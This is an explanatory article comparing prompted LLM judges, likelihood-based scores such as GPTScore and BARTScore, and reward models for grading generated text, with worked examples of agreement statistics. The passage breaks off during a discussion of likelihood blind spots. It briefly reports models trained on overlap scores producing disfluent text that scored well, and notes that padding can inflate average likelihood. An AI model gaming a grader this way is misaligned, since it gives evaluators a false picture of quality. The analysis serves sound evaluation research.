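# Reward models and likelihood-based scoring as alternatives to LLM-as-a-judge for evaluating generated text

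## What are the three ways to grade a text with a model, and how is a grader checked against people?

Human readers are still the standard for evaluating text written by language models, but they are slow and expensive, so most developers use a grader, an automatic method that assigns a score or preference to generated text. The dominant grader today is a general language model that receives the text with plain-language instructions and returns a written judgment. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model, and a model used this way is a prompted judge. Two other graders also use a language model but don't produce a written judgment. A likelihood score measures how probable the text is according to a model. Developers train a reward model to output a number, using texts that people have rated or compared.

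### One article and two summaries

Suppose a newspaper reports that a town will close the Harbour Street bridge from March until September while engineers replace its cables. Two systems summarize the article.

- Summary A: "Drivers lose the Harbour Street crossing for six months while engineers replace its cables."
- Summary B: "The Harbour Street bridge will close for good from March."

Summary A is right. Summary B reads well and is false.

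To use a prompted judge, an evaluator writes a prompt, the text a model receives as input. Here the prompt would contain the article, both summaries and a request to pick the better one. The reply might be: "A is better. According to the article, the closure ends in September, but B describes it as permanent." The evaluator could instead ask for a score from 1 to 5 for each summary.

To compute a likelihood score, the evaluator gives the model the article and an instruction to write, say, an accurate summary, then measures how probable the model finds summary A as the continuation, without asking it about quality. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they assign a probability to every token that could come next. The software looks up the probability of each token in the summary and multiplies these probabilities together. A text of three tokens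 with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. Over a hundred tokens the product becomes extremely small, so in practice evaluators add logarithms instead. In this example, −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11 add up to −2.41, the natural logarithm of 0.09. A log probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. The output for the two summaries might be −1.3 and −1.9 per token, with no explanation of the difference. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) builds a general-purpose grader on this quantity, on the assumption that a model given a description of good writing will assign a higher probability to good writing than to bad.

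A reward model takes in the article and one summary at a time and returns a single number for each, perhaps 2.1 for A and −0.4 for B. The number is not a mark out of anything. It comes from training on human preferences, and what it means depends on that training. (All the scores in this example are invented.)

Before these, the usual graders were simpler. BLEU, introduced for translation in 2002, and ROUGE, introduced for summaries in 2004, count the words and word sequences that a text shares with a reference, meaning an answer that a person has written or verified. If the reference is "The Harbour Street bridge will close from March until September for repairs," nine of the ten words in the false summary B appear in it, but only four of the fourteen words in summary A do, because A is a paraphrase. B therefore scores much higher on a plain count of shared words.

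Paraphrase is the best-known weakness of word overlap, but it has others. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) collects two decades of contradictory findings. For example, Rankel and colleagues (2013) found that the most popular variant of ROUGE was the weakest on a set of news summaries, while Peyrard and colleagues (2017) found that it was the best on another dataset. Overlap was also a poor training target, and *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how models trained to raise their overlap scores began to produce disfluent text that scored well. Measures such as BERTScore, which compare numerical representations of meaning, handle paraphrase better, but they can still rate a sentence and its negation as similar. Researchers then developed learned metrics, which are trained on human ratings of one task, such as translation.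 Once models could follow instructions, evaluators could often use them to grade text without a reference or this training.

Researchers use the names of these methods inconsistently. Oliva and colleagues, for example, classify GPTScore as LLM-as-a-judge, although it doesn't involve asking a model for a judgment. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are one family, since both take in generated text and output a measure of its quality, and that they look different mostly because separate research communities developed around them. Citations from one field to the other make up less than a tenth of the total. This separation makes graders harder to compare, because the communities test them on different benchmarks and often report different statistics.

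### How people give their judgments

Checking a grader means having people judge a batch of texts, running the grader on the same batch, and comparing the results. The possible comparisons depend on how the people judged the texts.

People often grade a text by rating it. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) combined 20 datasets of human judgments, with more than 70,000 items, into a benchmark called JUDGE-BENCH. In one dataset, people rate how plausible a reply is in a telephone conversation from 1 to 5. In another, they rate a translation from 0 to 100. Some tasks are yes-or-no, such as whether a one-sentence summary is consistent with its article.

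People can also compare answers instead of scoring each one separately. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a request, see answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the better one. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts read and ranked three long research reports on the same question, which took 45 to 50 minutes each time. People who compare answers don't have to apply an absolute scale consistently, but their votes don't show whether both answers were good or both were bad.

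Professional translators also mark errors, using a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). They highlight the faulty words and record each error's category and severity, and a formula turns these marks into a score. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), three translators evaluated every translation so that the researchers could test whether the same mistake in two systems' output received the same marks. Of these formats, error marking provides the most information and requires the most skill.

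### Four texts, six figures

Most reports of a grader's quality come down to one of five statistics. A small example shows how far apart they can lie. Four texts have received an average rating from people and a score from a grader:

| Text | People's rating (1–5) | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If people rank four texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and the grader ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the grader has made one mistake by swapping the middle two.

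*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the grader puts in the same order as people. Four texts make six pairs, so if the grader and people agree on the order of five, the pairwise accuracy is 5/6.

*Kendall's correlation* (τ) is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, all divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one.

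*Pearson's correlation* (r) uses the scores themselves and measures how close they come to a straight line when plotted against the ratings. The formula is r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²), where x̄ and ȳ are the average score and average rating.

*Spearman's correlation* (ρ) is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts.

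*Cohen's kappa* (κ) measures how much two raters agree beyond chance when they assign categories, such as pass and fail, or A, B and tie. It is calculated as κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category. A κ of 0 means the raters agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

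| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 5 / 6 | 83% |
| Kendall | (5 − 1) / 6 | 0.67 |
| Spearman | 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) | 0.80 |
| Pearson | from the scores above | 0.96 |
| Kappa, best two texts pass | (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) | 0 |
| Kappa, best three texts pass | (1 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) | 1 |

The same grader, with one mistake, can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the agreement measure and the pass mark. Pearson correlation is high because people and the grader both rate text 4 far below the rest, so swapping texts 2 and 3 barely lowers it. Kappa depends entirely on the pass mark. It is 0 if the mark falls between texts 2 and 3, but rises to 1 if the mark is low enough for both to pass.

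A pairwise accuracy of 75% for a reward model and a Spearman correlation of 0.6 for a prompted judge don't show which grader is better, because different measures of agreement can give very different figures for the same ratings. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 answers from 1 to 5. They gave the same mark 56% of the time and came within one point of each other 95% of the time, and their kappa was 0.43.

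Raw agreement percentages need the most care. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 prompted judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human comparisons between chat answers. The best judges matched people about 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.48 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it, because 85% agreement with two equally common answers would still give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the rest probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the percentage leaves out but the kappa includes.

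Kappa can be zero even when two checkers agree on almost every item. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how models use what they remember of a user's preferences, one checker approved all 200 test pairs and the other approved 199. Their raw agreement is 99.5%, but kappa is exactly 0 because checkers with these approval rates would also agree 99.5% of the time by chance. The zero is correct, since these approvals give no evidence that the two checkers would spot the same bad pair.

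Correlation does not reveal whether a grader is consistently too harsh or too lenient. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that marks everything 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its Pearson correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45. The harshness would not matter when ranking systems, but it would matter a great deal when deciding which answers are good enough to show a customer. Results in German law exams depend on a pass mark, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, reports a kappa for pass and fail alongside its correlations, as well as the average difference in points between the judge's grades and the human ones.

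Ties are a particular problem when comparing different kinds of grader. A prompted judge that marks from 1 to 5 gives many texts the same mark, while likelihood scores and most reward-model outputs have many decimal places and almost never tie. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on translation metrics, contains an example with 15 pairs in which one metric gets one pair wrong and another gets six wrong, if a tie counts as correct when people also judged the pair a tie. The usual versions of Kendall's correlation rate the better metric about equal to the worse one, or below it, because they don't count these matching ties as correct. Pairwise accuracy can count them, if whoever calculates it chooses to.

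### Single answers, whole datasets, rankings of systems

An evaluator who correlates a grader's scores with people's must also choose how to group the scores. Suppose five systems each answer the same ten prompts, giving fifty answers. The evaluator can compute a correlation across the five answers to each prompt and average the ten results, which measures agreement within a prompt. Another option is to compute one correlation across all fifty answers. Both methods measure response-level agreement because they use scores for individual answers. To measure system-level agreement, the evaluator first averages each system's ten scores, then correlates the grader's five averages with people's five averages.

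A correlation computed over a whole dataset can make a grader look better than it is. A grader that gives high scores to every summary of an easy article and low scores to every summary of a hard one will correlate well with people's ratings over the whole dataset, even if it cannot tell which of two summaries of the same article is better. Picking the best of several answers depends entirely on that ability. Fu and colleagues, following earlier work in each area, computed correlations within each prompt for summaries and translations but over the whole dataset for dialogue, so even the figures within their paper do not all measure the same thing.

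Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, tested how much the choice of correlation measure matters. They ranked 32 old and new graders of natural language generation (NLG) using twelve combinations of correlation and grouping. On the summarization data they show in detail, no two combinations produced the same ranking, and changing the grouping altered the ranking most. Pearson's correlation over the whole dataset separated graders most sharply and gave the most consistent rankings when they split the data in half. Those are statistical advantages, but they don't make it the right measure for someone choosing between answers to a single prompt.

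Graders usually agree with people more closely on systems than on single responses, because averaging cancels random errors. Hwang and colleagues compared an automatic evaluation of research reports with medals awarded by their experts, and found a Kendall correlation of 0.25 for single reports and 0.40 for the systems that wrote them. Researchers have often taken this pattern as reassurance that a judge can be unreliable on single answers and still rank systems properly.

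Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran a preregistered test of the claim that a judge's errors on single comparisons average out when it ranks systems, and the claim failed. Five prompted judges compared answers from nine systems on 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes, about 120 for each pair of systems. Every judge agreed poorly with people on single votes, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30, partly because the study kept only votes with a winner, while the judges could return a tie and did so on 12% to 22% of comparisons. The judges' rankings of the nine systems ranged from nearly useless to nearly right, with Kendall correlations from 0.17 to 0.89 and a median of 0.67. Averaging removes random error but not a consistent bias toward one company's style, and the worst judge, GPT-6 Luna, favoured Anthropic's systems far more than human voters did. The correlations are also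 sensitive to small changes, because nine systems form only 36 pairs and reversing the order of four of them accounts for the difference between 0.67 and 0.89.

A good result at one level is therefore weak evidence about another. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) tested graders on single answers and on rankings of systems, and the graders came out in a substantially different order even though the human data was the same. For system rankings, Kendall and Spearman correlations also penalize a grader as heavily for shuffling systems that are almost equally good as for a gross error. According to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), this is why the annual competition for translation metrics switched to Pearson correlation at the system level in 2014.

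### How far people agree with each other

Every figure so far treats human judgment as the truth, and people disagree. How much depends heavily on the task.

Han and colleagues chose a task with little room for opinion. Three experts compared each of 1,994 answers with a verified reference and marked it 0, 0.5 or 1. After a long pilot, they had to reach 80% accuracy before grading began. Their average kappa with one another was 0.80. Of 54 prompted judges, 27 did about as well or slightly better, so a kappa of 0.45 would be a bad result on this task.

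For the JUDGE-BENCH datasets, Bavaresco and colleagues report agreement between human raters as Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but also handles graded scales and more than two raters. For graded judgments, alpha ranged from 0.08, on the quality of chatbot replies about general topics, to 0.59, on whether a reply fits a written conversation. GPT-4o, a leading model when they ran the tests in 2024, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 with the graded human judgments. A correlation of 0.50 would be poor on some datasets and close to the best one can hope for on others.

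Experts often disagree with each other. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, they agreed on 55.0% of their preferences between research reports, with ties allowed. When the researchers kept only the cases where experts agreed, the correlation for systems rose from 0.40 to 0.60 with no change to the evaluation method. People are also inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but lower consistency on close calls is expected.

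Graders tend to do well where people agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each answer, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the answers. On that quarter, a prompted judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 for agreement with the human label, and its agreement fell as the people disagreed more. A benchmark builder can therefore raise every grader's score by dropping the items people disagree on, so it is important to know whether any were dropped.

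A grader can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, though researchers often treat human agreement as a ceiling. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time (a kappa of about 0.43), and the paper presents this as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their labels. That bound is too low. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs. If the others split two to one, a grader that always returned the majority's choice would match a randomly picked expert about 86% of the time and the majority every time. The upper bounds in JUDGE-BENCH, which compare one person's ratings with everyone's pooled ratings, have the same weakness. On a set of machine-written recipes, the human bound is 0.65 and GPT-4o reached 0.78, because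 a single person's ratings are noisier than the average a grader can learn to match.

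## How does GPTScore turn the probability of a text into a grade?

GPTScore builds on BARTScore, which Weizhe Yuan, Graham Neubig and Pengfei Liu introduced in 2021. BART is a language model with two halves: an encoder that takes in one text, and a decoder that assigns probabilities to the tokens of another. To grade a summary, an evaluator gives the article to the encoder and the summary to the decoder. The grade is the average log probability of the summary's tokens, given the article:

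BARTScore = (1/m) × Σ log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, s)

Here h is the summary, hₜ is its t-th token, m is the number of tokens in the summary, and s is the article. By default, the released code, *bart_score.py*, cuts off every text after 1,024 tokens, so the end of a long article has no effect on the grade.

The evaluator also has to choose a direction. Scoring the summary given the article measures how well the article supports the summary's words. In the bridge example, the false summary says the bridge is closing "for good", and these words should get a low probability after an article that says the closure ends in September. Scoring a reference given the summary measures how much of the reference the summary makes predictable. After the false summary, the words "until September" in the reference should get a low probability. *T5SCORE* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a later extension of BARTScore,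 calls the first direction precision and the second recall. In its preliminary tests on translations, the average of the two agreed with people better than either alone.

### Adding an instruction

A BARTScore grade doesn't refer to any particular quality. The same number has to serve for fluency, accuracy and everything else. GPTScore uses larger models that can follow instructions, and puts a description of the desired text in front of the text being graded. Fu and colleagues define the grade as

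GPTScore(h | d, a, S) = Σ wₜ log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, T(d, a, S), θ)

The text being graded is again h. The template T builds the prompt from d, which describes the task; a, which defines the aspect (the quality to be graded, such as fluency); and S, the context, which is either a source text or a reference. The model's parameters are θ, and wₜ is the weight of token t.

To grade a summary's fluency, the template opens with a request to generate "a fluent and grammatical summary" of the text that follows. Next come the article, the marker "Tl;dr" and the summary being graded. "Tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read") often comes before a summary online, so OpenAI suggested it as a prompt for summaries. The evaluator fills in the article and the summary and passes the whole string through the model once. The software then adds up the log probabilities of only the summary's tokens.

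Only a few words of the template change from one aspect to the next:

| Aspect | Definition in the paper, shortened | Wording in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Is it well-written and grammatical? | "a fluent and grammatical summary" |
| Coherence | How much does it make sense? | "a coherent summary" |
| Consistency | Is its information consistent? | "factually consistent summary" |
| Relevance | How relevant is it to its source? | "a relevant summary with consistent details" |

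These templates leave out the definition itself, which is a question. The wording for relevance also mentions consistency, so the two aspects overlap even before scoring.

Fu and colleagues chose the direction to match how people had made their ratings. For coherence and consistency, where the raters compared each summary with its article, the model goes from article to summary. For translations from Chinese, and for sentences that describe a table of data, it goes from a reference to the text. The template for translation asks the model to rewrite the reference and continues with "In other words" and the candidate translation, so the model never receives the Chinese original. GPTScore is therefore not a reference-free method on these two tasks. (In their 2023 preprint, Fu and colleagues name the source as the starting text for both tasks, but the reason they offer, that the source is unsuitable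 as input, only makes sense if the model starts from the reference, as in the published version.)

Evaluators can also place demonstrations, a few good examples in the same format, before the text being graded. They hope the model will then assign higher probabilities to texts that resemble these examples.

For dialogue, the template instead contains the conversation, a question such as "Are the responses of AI interesting?" and the options yes and no, ending with the answer "Yes". The grade is the probability of that answer, so it is a verdict probability, although the paper reports it under the same name as the other grades.

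### Adding or averaging

BARTScore divides the sum of the tokens' log probabilities by the number of tokens, while the formula for GPTScore is written as a sum. This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose one text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and another has six tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The first text has the higher sum, but the second has the higher average.

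| | Three-token text | Six-token text | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log probabilities | −2.30 | −3.07 | three-token text |
| Average per token | −0.77 | −0.51 | six-token text |

The sum favours the shorter text, even though every token in the longer text is more probable than any token in the shorter one, because each extra token adds another negative number. The research group EleutherAI ran into the same bias when using such sums to choose between possible answers to a question, as it describes in *multiple choice normalization*.

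Averaging creates a different bias, because a writer or a model in training could raise the average by padding a text with predictable words. Adding a token with a probability of 0.9 to the three-token text lowers its sum to −2.41 but raises its average from −0.77 to −0.60. The average also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so, as EleutherAI points out, averages from models that split text differently are not directly comparable. If two models both give a sentence a log probability of −4.6, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 14, the averages are −0.46 and −0.33.

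It isn't clear from the paper whether GPTScore sums or averages the tokens' log-probabilities. Fu and colleagues write that they treat every token equally, which would be true if every weight were 1 (a sum) or 1/m, where m is the number of tokens (an average). Anyone who reuses the method has to settle this before comparing texts of different lengths.

### What the experiments found

Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore with 19 models from the GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT and Flan-T5 families. The models range from 80 million to 175 billion parameters, and all of them predate ChatGPT. The tests covered 22 aspects and nine datasets. The paper reports 37 datasets, but that is the number of combinations of a dataset and an aspect. To save money, the researchers used 40 articles from each set of summaries and 100 items from each set of dialogues or data descriptions.

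The most detailed results are for SummEval, a collection of news summaries written by 16 systems and rated by people on four aspects. The table shows Spearman correlations with those ratings, computed within each article and then averaged across articles.

| Grader | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.208 | 0.148 | 0.262 | 0.141 |
| BARTScore, basic BART | 0.308 | 0.246 | 0.289 | 0.297 |
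| BARTScore, BART trained on news summaries | 0.358 | 0.381 | 0.359 | 0.425 |
| GPTScore without instruction, average of 19 | 0.404 | 0.358 | 0.313 | 0.380 |
| GPTScore with instruction, average of 19 | 0.414 | 0.372 | 0.322 | 0.402 |

All the likelihood scores agreed with human ratings better than word overlap did, most of them by a wide margin. GPTScore's main appeal was that it did this with existing models and no further training. It didn't clearly beat the older BARTScore, though. With a BART model given extra training on news summaries, BARTScore agreed with human ratings better than the average GPTScore backbone on every aspect except consistency. The comparison somewhat favors BARTScore, because the extra training used articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and SummEval's articles come from the same sources. On NEWSROOM, another set of news summaries, the same training slightly lowered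 BARTScore's agreement with human ratings.

Larger models did not reliably grade better. With instructions, the best backbone for coherence was a Flan-T5 model with 3 billion parameters (0.470), well ahead of the 175-billion-parameter text-davinci-001 (0.401). For consistency, text-davinci-001 was the best (0.475). In one case, the word-overlap metric ROUGE-1 did better than all 19 backbones. On REALSumm, where the human score measures how much of a reference's content a summary covers, ROUGE-1 reached 0.464 and none of the backbones scored above 0.451.

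Translation was harder, with an average correlation with experts' overall quality scores across the 19 backbones of 0.310 without instructions, 0.321 with them and 0.333 with demonstrations as well. For fluency, the average rose from 0.102 to 0.111 with instructions and to 0.160 when demonstrations were added. Demonstrations helped more than instructions, at least for fluency, but 0.160 is still a very low correlation.

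The effect of demonstrations also depended on the model and the data. With twelve examples, text-davinci-001 improved from 0.326 to 0.391 on overall translation quality, while text-davinci-003 barely changed (0.328 to 0.325). With only one or two examples, the smallest GPT-3 model got worse at judging accuracy. On BAGEL, a set of short descriptions of restaurants in Cambridge, demonstrations raised the GPT-3 models' average correlation for fluency from 0.329 to 0.434. On SFRES, a similar set about San Francisco, they lowered it from 0.309 to 0.261. Fu and colleagues attribute such differences to the choice of examples, which an evaluator would need human ratings to tune.

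### How much the named aspect matters

The results only weakly support the idea that an evaluator can use GPTScore to grade any quality by describing it. On SummEval, instructions raised the average correlation by 0.022 for coherence, 0.014 for fluency, 0.010 for consistency and 0.009 for relevance. Many of the gains for individual backbones are statistically significant, but they are small compared with the correlations the models reached without instructions. On NEWSROOM, the gains ranged from zero to 0.005.

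Even these gains may overstate the effect of naming an aspect. The instruction "Generate a coherent summary for the following text" adds both an aspect (coherence) and a task description (writing a summary) to the bare template. Fu and colleagues didn't test an instruction that described the task without naming an aspect, so some of the improvement might come from the task description.

Without instructions, the input consists only of an article and a summary, so the summary gets the same score whether the evaluator is interested in coherence or consistency. That score had an average correlation of 0.380 with people's ratings of coherence and 0.404 with their ratings of consistency. It can correlate with both because people's ratings of different aspects tend to rise and fall together. For example, a summary that makes no sense is rarely accurate. A grader that captures general quality will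 therefore correlate with ratings of every aspect.

The way GPTScore computes a grade is another reason to expect a small effect. The word "coherent" in the instruction can change a grade only by changing the probabilities of the summary's tokens. Much of a summary's log probability depends on things the word hardly affects, such as how predictable the bridge's name is or whether the summary copies a phrase from the article.

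The GPTScore paper doesn't grade summaries with the wrong instruction, which would directly test whether the score measures the named aspect. For instance, it could have asked for fluent summaries and compared the scores with ratings of consistency. If the score measures the named aspect, asking for consistent summaries should match those ratings clearly better. The closest experiment is on dialogue, where the grade is the probability of "Yes". Fu and colleagues used a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters to try to match people's ratings of how interesting a reply was. Asking whether the reply was interesting gave a correlation of 0.308 (0.369 in the appendix). Asking whether it was interesting, engaging and specific gave 0.486, and asking about seven qualities gave 0.514. The researchers present combining qualities as useful because it let the smaller model slightly outperform one with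 175 billion parameters. But if the best way to grade interest is to ask about correctness and relevance too, the score probably reflects a general impression of the reply.

A GPTScore for coherence is therefore best read as a measure of general quality that gives slightly more weight to coherence. Evaluators can't rely on changing one word of the instruction to distinguish a fluent but inaccurate summary from a clumsy but accurate one.

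### Two versions of GPT-3

The paper contains what looks like a contradiction about the two largest GPT-3 models. Both have 175 billion parameters, but text-davinci-003 had additional training on human feedback. In the introduction, Fu and colleagues write that 003 is worse than 001 in most settings. In the section on summaries, they write that it is significantly better. A count of the results with instructions resolves this:

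| Task | What the grade measures | 001 agrees better with people | 003 agrees better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | probability of the text | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Translation | probability of the text | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Descriptions of data | probability of the text | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dialogue | probability of "Yes" | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Both statements have some basis. The older model, 001, wins 25 of the 37 comparisons, but 17 of those wins come from dialogue. In the other 19 comparisons, where the grade is the probability of the text itself, 003 wins ten and 001 wins eight. On summaries, 003 also leads only slightly, with an average correlation of 0.512 over the ten summary comparisons, against 0.502 for 001.

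In dialogue, the average correlation with people's ratings of whole conversations is 0.543 for text-davinci-001 and 0.135 for text-davinci-003. For diversity and inquisitiveness, the scores from 003 are negatively correlated with people's ratings. Fu and colleagues write that they can't explain the difference without more information from OpenAI. One possibility is that training on human feedback pushes the probability of a short answer such as "Yes" towards 0 or 1, so that it no longer reflects small differences between conversations, but they don't test this. The wording of the question also matters. For specificity, the question is whether the replies are "generic or specific to the conversation", but the answer choices are yes and no, neither of which answers it. Text-davinci-001 had one of its lowest correlations there (0.214).

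So the paper is poor evidence that training on human feedback harms likelihood scores, because the harm it reports is almost entirely to yes-or-no answers, from one model, on one collection of 124 conversations.

### Training the probabilities on human ratings

GPTScore takes a model's probabilities as they are. T5Score, published later in 2023 by some of the people behind BARTScore, adjusts them until better texts become more probable. Qin and colleagues start with mT5, a multilingual model with an encoder and a decoder like BART's. They first train it on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, so that it learns to produce one from the other. Then they take two translations of the same sentence, one of which people rated higher, and train the model to minimize

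loss = max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + α × (r(better) − r(worse)))

where f is the average log probability of a translation, r is its human rating, and α is a constant that the researchers set. Suppose the ratings differ by 1.5 and α is 0.2. The better translation then has to lead by at least 0.3. If the model gives it −1.2 and the worse one −1.0, the loss is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and training raises the first probability and lowers the second. Once the scores are, say, −0.9 and −1.2, the loss is zero and this pair has no further effect. (These numbers are invented.) The larger the difference that people perceived, the larger the lead the model has to produce.

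The training helped. The table shows how well the 3.7-billion-parameter version of T5Score agrees with people on single translations, measured by a variant of Kendall's correlation. COMET is a learned metric that outputs a score directly.

| Grader | General ratings, 2020 | Expert error marks, 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.316 | 0.183 |
| T5Score before training on ratings | 0.333 | 0.193 |
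| T5Score after training on ratings | 0.360 | 0.223 |
| COMET | 0.354 | 0.209 |

Training on human ratings improved agreement by about 0.03 on both sets, enough to overtake COMET. But on summaries in several languages, the versions of T5Score trained on translation ratings did worse than those trained without them. Qin and colleagues suggest that training on one task had impaired the model for the other. Without ratings, T5Score beat all the other graders they tested on those summaries. An evaluator with no human ratings for a task may therefore do better to use the probabilities alone than to train on ratings from another task.

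T5Score can also grade a translation against the original sentence instead of a reference translation. This version agreed with people less than the reference-based version did overall, but the gap shrank as the researchers narrowed the comparison to the best translation systems. A reference is one person's translation, and when a system's output is about as good, differences from the reference are less likely to be mistakes.

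T5Score gives up the ability to grade a particular aspect of a text and produces only one overall grade. It also learns from the order of two translations, so Qin and colleagues warn that it may be worse at predicting a translation's rating than at predicting which of two translations is better. Because it depends on ratings for a task, T5Score is as much a learned metric as a likelihood score.

### Where likelihood scores remain in use

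GPTScore was used only briefly as a general-purpose grader. Within two months of the GPTScore preprint, G-Eval, which asks a model for a rating, reported closer agreement with human ratings on SummEval, and most developers moved to prompted judges. GPTScore can also give a bad text a high grade because the text is probable, and no template could fix this.

The same calculation is still common in evaluation software, but mostly for grading models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a widely used tool for testing language models, and UK AISI's *Perplexity* documents two Inspect scorers that use the probability of a given text. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability, so a lower value means a more probable text. In the example above, it is 2.15 for the three-token text and 1.67 for the six-token one. One of the scorers considers only the final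 tokens of a text, given everything before them, which is the same quantity that GPTScore uses, but the scorer uses it to grade the model rather than the text. In the documentation's example, the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the scorer measures the probability the model assigns to "Paris". A low probability counts against the model because the answer is known to be right.

In the same documentation, UK AISI recommends sending the model raw text, without the markers that chat software normally adds to show whose turn it is, because these markers distort the probabilities. This advice applies to anyone running GPTScore on a recent chat model.

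Other software uses likelihood scores to estimate how confident a model is in its own answer. *Length-Normalized Sequence Probability*, from a software library by the American healthcare company CVS Health, describes a score that is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to each token as it writes a response. This is the average log probability converted back to a number between 0 and 1, so the two texts in the example would get 0.46 and 0.60. LM-Polygraph, a toolkit that compares methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, includes BARTScore in its original role, as a measure of how good each answer was. The routine in its *Source code for lm_polygraph.generation_metrics.bart_score* closely follows the 2021 code.

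## When does a likelihood score mistake a probable text for a good one?

A likelihood score can work as a grade only if better texts are usually more probable. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) is based on this idea, assuming that a good summary or translation should be easy to generate from its source or a reference. This is plausible because language models learn from text that mostly makes sense, so they give garbled text a low probability. But they learn how often people write something, which isn't the same as how good it is.

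Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether people rate more probable text higher. They chose 100 machine-written continuations, ranging from very improbable to very probable, and 146 crowdworkers rated them. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell. For a prompt that opened a news story about the Atlanta Falcons, a continuation that drifted into repeating the prompt was more probable (log probability −14) than a sensible one (−74).

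Only about 0.5% of the texts the model produced by ordinary sampling lay beyond the turning point, so the assumption holds fairly well for typical output. It fails when texts are selected for being probable, as in beam search, which looks for the most probable text a model can write. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) analyzes ratings from 1 to 5 in which beam search averaged 2.00, the lowest of the generation methods, and human writing averaged 3.26. An evaluator who uses a likelihood score to pick the best of many answers is also selecting texts for being probable.

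### Bland, unusual, repeated and copied text

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a chatbot on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. After the question "what is your name?", the reply "I don't know" had a higher average log probability per token (−0.91) than "My name is Robert" (−1.55). "I don't know" appears in about one subtitle in 220 and can follow almost any question, while the probability of an informative reply is divided among thousands of names.

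A likelihood score can also be too low for a correct answer in unusual words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, leaving little for the correct answer, "whirlpool bath". When asked for the most populous country in North America, GPT-3 rates "USA" as more probable than "Canada", but "U.S. of A." as less probable. In a longer text, every correct but uncommon word lowers the score in the same way.

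He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, added faults to good texts and checked whether the scores fell. In one test they strung together common four-word phrases from Wikipedia, which produced gibberish such as "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". The gibberish had a perplexity of 11.6 under GPT-2, compared with 25.6 for real Wikipedia paragraphs, which means that GPT-2 assigned it a much higher probability. This didn't work on metrics for summaries and translations, probably because random phrases don't fit the source text.

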